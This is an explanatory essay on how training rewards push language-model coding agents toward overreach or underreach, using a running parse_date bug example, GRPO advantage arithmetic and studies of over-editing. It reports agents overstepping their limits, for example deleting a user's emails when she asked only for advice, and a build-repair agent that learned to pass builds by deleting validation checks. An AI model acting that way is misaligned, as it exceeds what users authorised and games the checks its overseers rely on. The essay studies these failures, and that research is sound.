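# How training incentives push language-model agents toward overreach or underreach

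## What overreach and underreach mean, and how agents are trained

A language-model agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a file editor, a command line, a web browser or an email account, to work through a task over many steps with little supervision. Users complain that some agents do more than anyone asked, such as editing files or sending messages that weren't part of the job, and that others stop before the job is finished. The usual names for these problems are overreach and underreach. Both depend partly on how developers train the model and partly on how they set up the software around it.

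A small request shows the difference. A user asks a coding agent to fix `parse_date`, a Python function that turns text into a date. When the text is empty or contains only spaces, the function raises an error and the program crashes. The user wants it to return `None`, Python's value for "nothing here", instead. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) uses a very similar bug as its running example.

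Suppose three agents take the job. The first adds one line at the top of the function, `if not text.strip(): return None`, which returns `None` if the text is empty or contains only spaces. The second adds the same line and also rewrites two neighboring functions, `format_date` and `parse_time`, in a different style. The third adds `if not text: return None`, which handles empty text, but text made only of spaces still crashes the program. The third agent never tests that case and reports that the bug is fixed.

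The agent that rewrote the neighboring functions overreached, because it did more than its instructions asked or allowed. The agent that left the spaces failing underreached if it could have handled them, because underreach means stopping before finishing or checking requested work that the agent is able to do. Both labels depend on what the user asked for. If the user had asked for a general cleanup of the date code, the rewrite would have followed the instructions and the one-line fix would have fallen short. If the user had written "just the empty string for now", the third patch would have been right.

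### Where the boundary of a request lies

Users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so a coding agent has to infer its scope from context, as *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Users also don't want an agent that does only what their literal words cover. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for model behavior, calls for agents to fill in the details of an underspecified request on their own while carefully controlling side effects. Adding a test for the empty string is a gray area. The user never mentioned one, but many projects expect a test with every bug fix, and there it would count as allowed. A new version of `parse_time` is hard to justify in the same way.

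Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, make the boundary explicit by writing an "authorization contract" for each task. The contract states the user's instruction, the criteria for completing it, and the specific actions that fall outside it. For the date bug, the completion criterion would be that both kinds of input return `None`, and the actions outside the instruction would include editing any other function. A judge then reads the full record of the agent's work and decides separately whether the agent completed the task and whether it took any of the actions listed as outside the instruction.

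Under this scheme, having access to a tool does not give an agent permission to use it. An agent that can delete the files in a workspace may still have no authority to delete them. An agent can also overreach without causing harm. Zhang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent which emails in her inbox she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but it also archives several threads and deletes a handful of promotional messages. She loses nothing of value, but the agent still overstepped because she had asked for advice and kept the decision for herself.

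An agent can also overreach without changing anything in the world. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach, such as telephoning an airport when the task called for no phone call, from data overreach, such as reading a user's bank activity to help with a travel budget. Both may look helpful. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) draws the line at what the user understood they had delegated. This differs slightly from what the user said, since people sometimes grant more in words than they realize. Using the user's words as the standard has the practical advantage that an outside observer can check them.

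In programming, overreach is easiest to measure as over-editing, which Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, define as a repair that works but changes more code than the minimal fix requires. Over-editing is close to overreach, but it depends on what the fix needed rather than what the user permitted. The extra test for the empty string, for example, is unnecessary to the repair, but the user may welcome it. Similarly, Goel and colleagues count a block of code as unneeded if the tests still pass without it. Because the developer may still have wanted that code, they treat the count as an upper bound on true excess.

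The nearest established term for underreach is premature termination. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), which builds a taxonomy of delegation failures from users' Reddit posts, uses the term for an agent that stops, abandons or defers a task before completing it, for instance by declaring an arbitrary stopping point or handing unfinished work back. The taxonomy also covers mistakes about when to ask, such as deleting files or dropping a database table without seeking confirmation, which is overreach, or repeatedly requesting confirmation after the user has said to proceed. Repeated requests are in effect a form of underreach, since the work waits until somebody answers.

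Inability is a different problem. If the third agent had tried a string of spaces, failed several times to handle it, and said so, it would have reached the limit of its competence. Mittal and colleagues leave such pure capability shortfalls out of their taxonomy. A single unfinished patch looks the same in both cases, but repeated runs help to tell them apart. If the same agent handles the spaces in most attempts, or does so as soon as someone tells it to continue, lack of ability does not explain the early stop.

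Misreading the request is a separate problem. An agent that returns the text `"None"` instead of the value `None`, or repairs a similar function in another file, has done the wrong task, though it may have done about as much work as the user wanted. A misreading can also look like overreach in the finished patch. For example, an agent might rewrite the whole date module because it took "fix date parsing" to mean the module. A clearer request should prevent that mistake, but it may not help with an agent that expands every task it gets.

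The two failures can also occur together. A fourth agent might rewrite `format_date` and `parse_time` and still leave the program crashing on spaces. Overreach and underreach are therefore not opposite ends of a single scale.

### The model and its harness

An agent consists of a model and a harness, which developers build separately. The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, permissions, prompts and limits. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the harness processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

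In the date bug example, the harness first sends the model the user's request, standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of the available tools. The model produces text that includes a tool call, such as one to open the file containing `parse_date`. The harness carries out the call and appends the result to the conversation, and the model produces its next step from the longer text. This repeats until the model ends the task or the harness reaches a limit on time, steps or length.

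Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems by scoring what they do. In its terms, the policy is the rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a setup in which the language model supplies the policy. The environment is whatever responds to the actions, which here means the files, the command line and the tests. An episode is one complete training attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final score, and a trajectory is the record of its actions and results.

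*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) defines the action at every turn as either a tool call or a "finish" action, which ends the episode and returns the final answer. Training can therefore raise or lower the probability of stopping, just as it can for opening a file. The third agent underreached by choosing to finish when one more check would have exposed the remaining crash.

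### The stages of training

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict each next token (a word or a fragment of one) in an enormous amount of text, including a lot of code. Pretraining gives the model most of its knowledge of Python and of what bug reports look like, but does not yet teach it to carry out requests reliably. A purely pretrained model that receives the report about `parse_date` might produce a fix, or it might continue with a second bug report, since one often follows another on the web.

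Developers next fine-tune the model on example trajectories, which are records of agents doing tasks properly. Each record contains the request, every tool call and its result, and the closing message. People write some of these records, and models generate others, which developers can filter for success. The model again learns by predicting the next token, but the loss typically applies only to the agent's own turns, so that the model learns to issue commands and not to imitate the computer's replies. It also learns the format of a tool call and the working habits in the examples, such as how much code to change in a fix and which checks to run before the closing message.

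Preference data supplies a different kind of signal. A person or another model sees two outputs for the same request and marks the better one. Developers often use many such judgments to train a reward model, a model that takes an output and returns a single number for its quality. In the standard method the two scores, $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, determine the predicted chance that a judge prefers output $a$ to output $b$:

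$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded judgments as well as possible. Reinforcement learning can then push the agent's model toward outputs that score highly. Other methods skip the reward model and train the agent's model directly on the pairs. In either case, if a judge compares the one-line fix with the patch that also rewrites two functions, whatever the judge happens to like becomes part of the training signal.

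The last stage is reinforcement learning in environments with tools. Developers prepare many tasks, each with a starting state (a code repository containing a bug, for example), a set of tools and an automatic grader. The model attempts a task, the grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Formally, the aim is to maximize the expected reward, which is the average score over all the tasks and the attempts the current model would make at them.

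The score is very often an outcome reward, which depends only on the final result. Tests are the natural choice for code. According to Anthropic, SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software issues, passes a patch only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the ones that already worked. Training environments can use the same check, with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise. The one-line fix to `parse_date` would earn 1, and so would the patch that rewrites the neighboring functions, as long as it breaks no test. The unfinished patch would also earn 1 unless a test covers a string of spaces.

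Tasks without tests need other graders, and some designs score more than the outcome. *Agent World Model* (2026) trains tool-using agents with a reward that depends on both tool-call format and the final result. A tool call in the wrong format immediately ends the episode with a reward of −1. If the episode ends normally, a language model with supporting code judges the result, and every action in the episode receives that score.

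Developers vary the order of these stages and repeat some of them, which makes it hard to trace a behavior to its cause. By the time users run a released model in a particular harness, it has gone through all of this training. If it rewrites neighboring functions, users can't tell from that behavior which stage taught it to, or whether any single stage did. The clearest test is to train two versions that differ in only one part of their training and compare them in the same harness.

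### How a score changes the model

A reward of 1 means little by itself. On an easy task nearly every attempt earns it, and on a hard one it may mark the first success in a hundred. The algorithm needs a baseline, and older methods trained a second large model, a critic, to estimate one. Group-relative training, usually known by the abbreviation GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), does without the critic. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's own average serves as the baseline. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gives the formula for the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts:

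$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

The formula subtracts the group's mean reward from $r_i$, the reward of that attempt, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how widely they spread.

Suppose the model attempts the date bug eight times and two attempts pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The algorithm makes the actions in the passing attempts more probable and those in the failing attempts less probable, in proportion to their advantages. When the model later works on a similar bug, it is somewhat more likely to behave as it did in the two passing attempts.

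If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group doesn't push the model toward any attempt, however much the attempts differed in other respects. Implementations guard against dividing by zero here; the version in *OR Else* (2026) sets a small minimum for the denominator. If only one attempt in eight passes, its advantage rises to about +2.65, because the standard deviation shrinks when nearly all the results agree. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation produces larger advantages for questions the model gets almost always right or almost always wrong.

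The update also commonly includes clipping, which removes the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one step, and a penalty that discourages the model from drifting too far from a fixed reference copy. *AgentMath* (2025), which applies the method to whole trajectories of reasoning and tool use, drops the penalty to leave more room for exploration.

With an outcome reward, every token the model produced in an attempt receives the same advantage. Suppose one of the two passing attempts above contained both the line that fixed `parse_date` and a rewrite of `parse_time`. The tokens in the fix and the rewrite would all get an advantage of +1.73.

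## How a reward moves an agent toward doing more or doing less

Training generally makes a habit more common when attempts that contain it score higher, on average, than attempts that don't. A single rewrite of `parse_time` that happens to appear in a successful attempt has little effect, because a similar rewrite will appear in a failing attempt on another task, and training will then make it less likely.

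### The value of one more step

Suppose an agent has a patch that may already be good enough. It can finish, or it can take one more step, such as another edit or another check. Let $\Delta p$ be the change that the step makes to the probability of success, $\Delta q$ any change in a judge's score for quality, and $c$ the price that the reward puts on the step, for instance through a deduction for length. All three are in points, with full success worth 100. Training reinforces the step when

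$$\Delta p + \Delta q > c$$

and discourages it when the price is larger than the gains. The user's own costs and benefits matter only if the reward measures them, in which case they change one of these terms.

A reward can reinforce an edit that leaves the user worse off, as an example with invented numbers shows. While fixing `parse_date`, an agent also adds a guard against empty text to `format_date`. Across many similar tasks, patches with an extra guard pass 72% of the time instead of 70%, because a test occasionally needs it. The reward deducts 0.5 points for the added tokens, which leaves a gain of 1.5 points, so training reinforces the edit. But a reviewer now has to read the guard and work out whether any other code relied on the old error, a burden equivalent to losing 5 points. If a point of pass probability is worth one point to the user, the edit leaves her 3 points worse off.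 If the reward had also deducted the reviewer's 5 points, the edit would have scored −3.5 and training would have discouraged it.

Now suppose the agent could run the repaired function on a string of spaces before finishing. The check is worth 5 points to the user because it sometimes exposes a crash she would otherwise find later. No test covers that case, so the check adds nothing to the score, and the reward again deducts 0.5. Training therefore discourages a step the user would have wanted.

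Raising the penalty to 3 points per step would make the extra edit score −1 and start to disappear, but the useful check would score −3 and disappear faster. To encourage the check, the developers would have to measure what it achieves, for example by adding a test with a string of spaces. Even then, the check would improve the agent's score only if the agent went on to fix the crash it found.

The push in the first example is weak. With about 71% of attempts passing, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 45 points, so a gain of 1.5 points changes the advantage by about 0.03. That is too small to notice among the chance differences in any one group of eight, but over many thousands of attempts, a small push in a constant direction adds up while the chance differences tend to cancel out.

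The speed also depends on how common the step already is. In the simplest case, one adjustable number, the log-odds of taking the step, determines its frequency $f$. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the log-odds is $f(1-f)\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the net gain $\Delta p + \Delta q - c$. The factor $f(1-f)$ is 0.25 for a step that appears in half of all attempts and about 0.02 for one that appears in 2% of them. If the model never takes the step, the factor is zero, and training provides no evidence that the step would have raised the reward.

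*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that supports this picture. They made a grader for arithmetic problems wrongly accept answers that contained a particular trigger. The drop in accuracy tracked the trigger's reward gain multiplied by how often the model used the trigger at the start. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time, because the gain was too small.

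### Pushed, uncorrected or inherited

In both worked examples, the reward pushes the agent toward a behavior, but a reward can also have no effect on a behavior. If rewriting a neighboring function never changes the test results and loses no points, attempts with and without the rewrite score the same, so training doesn't correct the habit. In that case, the habit usually comes from pretraining or from the example trajectories. If the people and models who produced those trajectories tidied nearby code whenever they fixed a bug, the agent will have learned to do the same before its first graded attempt.

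A scope-blind reward, which doesn't depend on whether the agent stayed within what was asked, can push the agent toward either overreach or underreach. In the `format_date` example, the tests didn't measure scope, but the reward pushed toward overreach because the extra edit sometimes turned a fail into a pass.

There is some evidence that reinforcement learning preserves behavior that the reward doesn't measure. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small language model on math, science questions and tool use with GRPO, rewarding only success and adding no explicit penalty for drifting from the starting model. As accuracy on the new task rose, scores on unrelated benchmarks stayed nearly unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on examples lowered them. They argue that reinforcement learning reweights outputs the model already produces, so among equally good solutions it tends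 to settle on those closest to the starting model. It is plausible that an agent will likewise keep tidying nearby code if the tidying never affects its score, but this is an inference, because they measured abilities and not habits such as edit size.

The base model also limits what a reward can push an agent toward. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) summarizes a prominent view that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of behaviors the base model could already produce. The trained model does better when both models get only a few tries at a problem, but the base model often catches up when both get many.

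*Echo Chamber* (2025) started with small models pretrained on known mixtures of math data. Reinforcement learning amplified one inherited style of solution and suppressed the others. The amplified style was usually the one that had performed best after pretraining, as the marginal-step model predicts. But in one case, after the experimenters doubled one dataset, the model converged on that dataset's style and ended up less accurate. Training can therefore strengthen a habit even when an alternative would have scored better.

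### Telling the causes apart

The first comparison is between checkpoints, copies of the model saved before and after a stage of training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) compared checkpoints of OLMo 3 in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. The rate rose from 12% after fine-tuning on examples to 32% after training on preference pairs, then stayed stable through the final stage of reinforcement learning.

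Comparing checkpoints shows when the change happened, but not what in the preference stage caused it. To find the cause, Blank and colleagues trained two versions of the model on the same prompts and responses from one part of the preference data, reversing only the labels for which response in each pair was better. One version gave in 35% of the time and the other 0.6%. The difference must come from the labels, since nothing else changed. Giving in is a different behavior from overreach, but the same design would work for studying overreach.

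A training stage's name doesn't reliably indicate its effect. Blank and colleagues also tested the official checkpoints of Tülu 3, which went through the same sequence of stages, and found a slight decrease after preference training. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) reports that other habits Tülu 3 had picked up from its fine-tuning examples increased in some cases and decreased in others during the later stages, but generally did not disappear.

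Part of the difficulty is that each training stage starts from the model the previous stage produced. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models through five different sequences of stages and varied how often the training examples matched one demographic group's opinions. For some models that already leaned toward one group, no mixture of examples restored an even balance if the sequence included GRPO. Liu and colleagues note that GRPO's signal weakens when most attempts give the same answer. In the formula above, $f(1-f)$ approaches zero as $f$ approaches 1. An agent that rewrites neighboring functions in nearly every attempt may be hard to correct for the same reason, even with a reward that penalizes the rewriting.

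Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, isolated the effect of the reward by training two code-repair models with the same data and settings but different rewards. In their experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model on Verilog, a hardware design language, 36.7% of the original model's repairs were both correct and no larger than the known minimal fix. Training on correctness alone lowered that share to 8.5%, while training with an added penalty for large edits raised it to 68.1%. Both trained versions passed the tests between 68% and 69% of the time.

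The model cannot simply have inherited the large edits, because it made minimal repairs far more often before the correctness-only training. The second run shows that a different reward prevents them. The two runs don't show how much of the change came from larger edits passing more often and how much from the training procedure itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that even random rewards improved one family of math models, with less consistent benefits in other families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) sets out conflicting explanations for such gains. Some researchers credit the model's memory of test problems from pretraining, and others credit the clipping step in the update, which may favor behavior that already has a high probability. A third run with random rewards would show whether the procedure alone also changes edit size in code repair. Researchers could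 also check within each group whether the attempts with larger edits passed more often.

The mix of training tasks also has to stay fixed. In the controlled experiments of *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning trained the model to use the reasoning style that suited each type of problem, so how often it used a style closely followed the share of problems that called for it. An agent trained mostly on large refactoring jobs might make more large edits overall, even if the reward never favored a large edit on a small bug.

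Comparisons between released products can't meet any of these conditions. Zhu and colleagues gave 20 frontier models an identical one-line bug. Among the models whose five attempts all passed, the median patch ranged from 2 to 60 inserted lines, and the newest releases were not always more restrained than the models they replaced. This range shows that small patches are possible and that some models don't make them, but the products differ in every part of their training at once.

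### Paying for the measured task

Economists have studied a similar problem in how employers pay people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model an employer who can measure some of a worker's tasks but not others. The worker receives a fixed wage plus a rate $\alpha_i$ for measured output on task $i$, and her effort has a personal cost $C$. She adds effort $t_i$ to a task until the pay for a little more equals its cost to her:

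$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i}$$

If the burden of work depends only on a worker's total effort, and not on how she divides it among tasks, a strong financial incentive for one task draws her hours away from tasks that pay nothing. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may drill basic skills instead of encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

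When only part of a job can be measured, the best contract may contain no performance pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom's first proposition concerns a home contractor whose customer can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worth nothing without the unmeasured part, a fixed wage beats any contract that pays for speed. This result depends on their assumption that people willingly do some work without extra pay. The conclusion also changes when the tasks support each other. For example, if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach creative thinking, schools have more reason to pay teachers for test scores.

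For a trained agent, the reward takes the place of pay, and the measured task is often passing tests. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, formally apply the model to such agents. They assume that an agent has a finite budget of effort and behaves as if it were dividing that budget to maximize a blend of the measured reward and the designer's real goal. Under these assumptions, qualities outside the evaluation never get more effort than they should, and typically get less. They also allow for effort that improves several qualities at once, as careful reasoning can, which weakens the distortion but rarely removes it.

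This account explains the unrun check on `parse_date` well if tokens are scarce or carry a price, because tokens spent on the check can't be spent on work that earns reward. If tokens are plentiful and free, the agent can do both, so it may still run the check even though the reward ignores it. The account explains overreach less well. Leaving `format_date` alone takes no effort, so the agent can't have made the extra edit because it diverted effort from restraint. A closer parallel is Holmstrom and Milgrom's example of a worker on piece rates who abuses shared equipment because her pay depends on her output but not on the wear to the machine.

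The analogy with employees also has limits. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, point out that human agents already have their own interests, whereas an AI system's goal is set by its designer. They still see a problem, since the reward the designer writes down can differ from what people want. But incentives work differently on a model. Effort carries no penalty for a model unless the reward or the harness imposes one. A worker can respond to a new pay scheme as soon as she reads it, while GRPO can reinforce only steps that appear in the model's attempts. And if a school drops test-based pay, a teacher can change her lessons the following week, but a released model keeps its trained habits, even with no reward present, until someone retrains it or finds instructions that override them.

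The fixed wage doesn't carry over either, because a reward that never varies gives GRPO nothing to reinforce, so the model's behavior doesn't change. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should restrict a worker's outside activities most when the work itself is hard to measure. This remedy carries over more directly, since a harness can deny an agent write access to files outside the task.

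## Test-based rewards and unneeded code changes

How a test-based reward affects the size of a patch depends on how the tests respond to changes nobody asked for.

### How tests score a patch

SWE-bench and its successors give the agent a reported issue and the repository as it stood before the real fix. When the agent finishes, the grader applies its patch and, as Epoch AI explains, runs fail-to-pass tests, which the patch must make pass, and pass-to-pass tests, which it must not break. For the date bug, a fail-to-pass test might check that `parse_date("")` returns `None`, and a pass-to-pass test might check that an ordinary date still parses correctly.

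*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trains a repair agent with tests of this kind. The agent can revise its patch up to five times, using feedback from one fail-to-pass test whose code it can't see. It earns 1.5 if its first patch passes every official test and 1.0 if a revised patch does. A patch that passes only the selected test earns 0.2, a valid patch that fails that test earns 0.1, and an invalid patch earns nothing. A patch that modifies the tests counts as invalid, but the formula otherwise has no term for the size of the patch or for whether the issue called for each change.

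The pass-to-pass tests give some protection against overreach, but only for behavior they cover. If an agent's rewrite of `format_date` changes how the function handles dates before 1900, and no test uses such a date, the patch keeps its full score.

The fail-to-pass tests also protect only partly against underreach. Tao and colleagues describe a bug in Django, a Python web framework, where the agent's first patch checked an argument's type only if the argument wasn't empty, so it didn't check empty lists. A test with an empty list exposed the gap, and the agent fixed it. If no test had used an empty list, the unfinished patch could have earned full reward.

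Revising patches to satisfy poor tests can also make them worse. Before any of this training, Tao and colleagues' repair agent solved 61.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks without test feedback. When it revised its patches to satisfy tests written by the same small model, it solved only 57.3%. With tests from a stronger model, it solved 65.3%.

### Eight attempts at one bug

Suppose a GRPO group contains eight attempts at the date bug. Four are narrow patches that change only `parse_date`, and four are broad patches that also rework the neighboring functions. The tests include a string of spaces, which two narrow patches and one broad patch mishandle. The broad patches do better because they clean up the text at several points, so they are more likely to deal with the spaces somewhere.

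Five of the eight attempts pass, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each passing attempt has an advantage of about +0.775 and each failing one about −1.291. The average advantages are

$$\text{broad: } \frac{3(0.775) - 1.291}{4} \approx +0.26 \qquad \text{narrow: } \frac{2(0.775) - 2(1.291)}{4} \approx -0.26$$

A narrow patch that passes gets the same +0.775 as a broad patch that passes. Broad patches score higher on average only because fewer of them fail. Over many groups like this one, the model would learn to write more broad patches.

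The model would also learn the parts of those patches that didn't affect the result. A new version of `parse_time` has no effect on the string of spaces, but if it usually appears in the same patches as the useful cleanup, its tokens get the same average of +0.26. Training can separate the two edits only if some attempts contain one without the other.

Suppose broad and narrow patches both pass three quarters of the time. In about two thirds of groups, one kind will do better by luck, but each kind will do so equally often. Training therefore doesn't consistently favor broad patches, but it also doesn't correct a model that already writes them.

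Training could instead favor the narrow fix if broad patches often broke a pass-to-pass test. For example, if half of the broad patches passed and three quarters of the narrow ones did, the two averages would swap signs.

### Passing the build by removing the checks

Some edits raise the pass rate by weakening the check. In *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair*, Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B to repair failed software builds at LinkedIn. They collected about 1,000 real problems, and about 81% of the errors involved dependencies, the outside packages a project relies on. They first fine-tuned the model on successful trajectories, then used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with four attempts per problem. Each attempt earned a reward of 1 if the build succeeded and 0 otherwise. In their full repair system, a language model also judged whether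 a fix reduced test coverage, but they turned this judge off during reinforcement learning and relied on manual spot checks.

After 1,000 training steps, success on held-out problems had risen from 17% to 24%. The original model typically searched for files, read them, wrote a change, ran the build and then queried a knowledge base for help. In the trained model, 71% of tool calls ran the build, 14% upgraded a dependency, and about 15% went to the other eight tools, including the one for requesting help. The agent also learned to rerun builds, which can help when the infrastructure is unreliable.

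Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues liken the trained agent to an experienced engineer who goes straight to the cause. The agent may also have overfit to its training environment, since the gain nearly disappeared when they tested it in the full repair system. Their results don't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of reinforcement learning, because the trained model had gone through both.

After training was extended to 3,000 steps, the success rate rose to 65%, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code. This was overreach, because a request to repair a build doesn't authorize an agent to delete the build's checks. It could also be underreach, if the original fault remained and the agent could have fixed it.

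The reward is the most likely cause, since deleting a check can turn a failing build into a passing one and the score didn't penalize it. The judge that might have flagged the deletions was off. Zhu, Karpovich and colleagues report no equally long run with the judge on, so we don't know whether it would have prevented the deletions. They also don't say how many of the successful repairs depended on deleting checks.

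### How much of a patch the tests need

Most unneeded changes are harder to notice than a deleted check. To measure them, Goel and colleagues analyzed 7,660 trajectories that ended in a passing patch, from 18 models running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of Python issues, and 932 came from the DeepSWE benchmark, whose longer tasks span five languages and mostly call for new features.

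Goel and colleagues replayed the agent's edits in each trajectory and divided the final patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. They then reverted one block at a time and reran the task's tests. A block counted as needed if the tests failed without it. For example, the patch that fixes `parse_date` and also rewrites `format_date` and `parse_time` has three blocks. Only the fix is needed, so two thirds of the blocks are unneeded. The researchers graded human developers' patches in the same way.

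On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 1.09 times as many lines outside test files as the developers did, and 0.86 times as many when counting only code. With test files included, the ratio was 2.33, but that figure exaggerates the difference because SWE-bench stores the developers' tests separately from their patches.

Goel and colleagues define "extra edits" as all changes to tests, plus every other changed block that isn't needed to pass the tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra edits were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and the rest were comments and formatting. On DeepSWE, 58% were code and 26% were tests.

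Many users would welcome the added tests. To check their quality, Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests detected 68% of them, compared with 46% for the existing tests in the same files and 77% for the official tests. About 5% of the planted bugs were caught by the agents' tests but missed by the official ones. The added tests don't directly raise an agent's benchmark score, because the grader restores the original test files before scoring a patch.

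On average, 11% of the code blocks in a SWE-bench Verified patch were unneeded. This average is low partly because more than half of the patches contain a single code block, which counts as needed because removing it would bring back the bug. Across all patches, 3,987 of about 15,190 code blocks (26%) were unneeded. On DeepSWE, the average per patch was about 20%.

### Why the comparison with developers reverses

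Developers also write code that the tests don't need. On SWE-bench Verified, such code made up an average of 13.6% of the blocks in a developer's patch and 11.3% in an agent's. Eleven of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, and four showed no clear difference. The three that left more were all versions of Google's Gemini Flash. On DeepSWE, agents and developers left about the same amount.

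A block that the tests don't need may still do something the developer wanted, so these figures alone don't show that agents are slightly more restrained than people. Goel and colleagues therefore applied a stricter check. For each apparently unneeded block, a language model wrote short scripts that call the changed code with various inputs. The researchers ran the scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. If the developer's version behaved like the full patch, they reclassified the block as needed.

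The check reclassified 35% of the agents' blocks and 84% of the developers'. The average share of unneeded code fell to 7.5% for agents and 3.0% for developers, so the agents' share was now higher.

The rule favors developers because their patch is the standard of comparison. Any developer block that changes the scripts' output matches that standard automatically, but an agent's block matches only if it reproduces a choice the developer happened to make. When Goel and colleagues instead counted every block that changed behavior as needed, whoever wrote it, agents again had a slightly lower share of unneeded blocks than developers, at 2.2% against 3.0%. Whether agents overreach more than developers therefore depends on how far the developer's choices define what the issue called for.

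The scripts showed that 89% of the agents' blocks that the tests didn't need changed the program's behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error on nearby inputs. For 45% of them, the developer's version behaved like the patch without the block. These are the best candidates for real overreach, since the person who fixed the issue made no such change. Only 11% had no effect on any script, so a reviewer can't safely skip code just because the tests pass without it. The percentages depend on which model writes the scripts. On a sample that two models both examined, one model's scripts showed behavior changes in 89% of blocks and the other's in 81%.

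### Excess that comes with the fix

Goel and colleagues had expected much of the unneeded code to be left over from debugging, such as a forgotten print statement or a guard the agent added to test a theory. Before the main experiments, they registered thresholds for this hypothesis. They would keep it if the agent had written at least 40% of the unneeded blocks during debugging steps, and would reject it and look for causes in training if the share was below 15%.

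Debugging steps accounted for 26% of unneeded blocks of all kinds, which is between the two thresholds. But nearly all the blocks from debugging steps were regression tests that the agents had written before the fix. Debugging steps accounted for only 154 of the 3,987 unneeded code blocks, or 4%. The steps in which agents wrote the fix accounted for 83%, and later revisions for 11%.

The rejection of the hypothesis depends on the switch to code alone, which Goel and colleagues acknowledge making after a pilot. If revisions also count as debugging, the share rises to 14.8% and the hypothesis is still rejected, but only narrowly. A language model labeled the purpose of each step, and no person checked the labels.

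Agents add most of the excess code before their own tests first pass. In 3,035 trajectories, the agent kept editing after all its tests had passed for the first time. Goel and colleagues rewound 3,031 of these to that point. The early patches contained only 2% fewer code blocks than the final ones, and 97% of the early patches already passed the official tests. Making agents stop as soon as their tests passed would therefore prevent little unneeded code.

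### What the patches reveal about training

Because the unneeded code is added along with the fix, it probably comes from the model and not from a failure to clean up. The harness also seems to matter little. When Goel and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5's patches for the same tasks under different harnesses, the average share of needed code differed by less than one percentage point.

But Goel and colleagues studied only released models, not the earlier checkpoints that could show when a habit appeared. They also analyzed only successful trajectories, so they can't tell whether broad patches pass more often than narrow ones. In the example with eight attempts, that difference determines whether training favors broad or narrow patches.

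On SWE-bench Verified, the rank correlation between a model's solve rate and its share of needed code was −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Sonnet left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. This is weak evidence against the idea that training models to pass tests encourages broad patches, because if it did, the models that solve the most tasks might also leave the most unneeded code.

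On DeepSWE the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks did leave more unneeded code. It was still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved. Broad patches may help more on long tasks, where hidden tests cover many requirements and an extra guard has more chances to matter. But the correlation covers only 17 models, and a more capable model might write more thorough code for reasons unrelated to the reward.

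Experiments that vary only the reward are better evidence that the reward causes unneeded changes. Ke and colleagues' Verilog runs are one example. In Zhu, Lim and Kan's experiments, a correctness-only reward produced nearly four times the excess edit distance of a reward that also counted edit size. Those experiments used small models on short programs, and nobody has published the equivalent comparison for a frontier agent working in a full repository.

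### Removing the excess afterward

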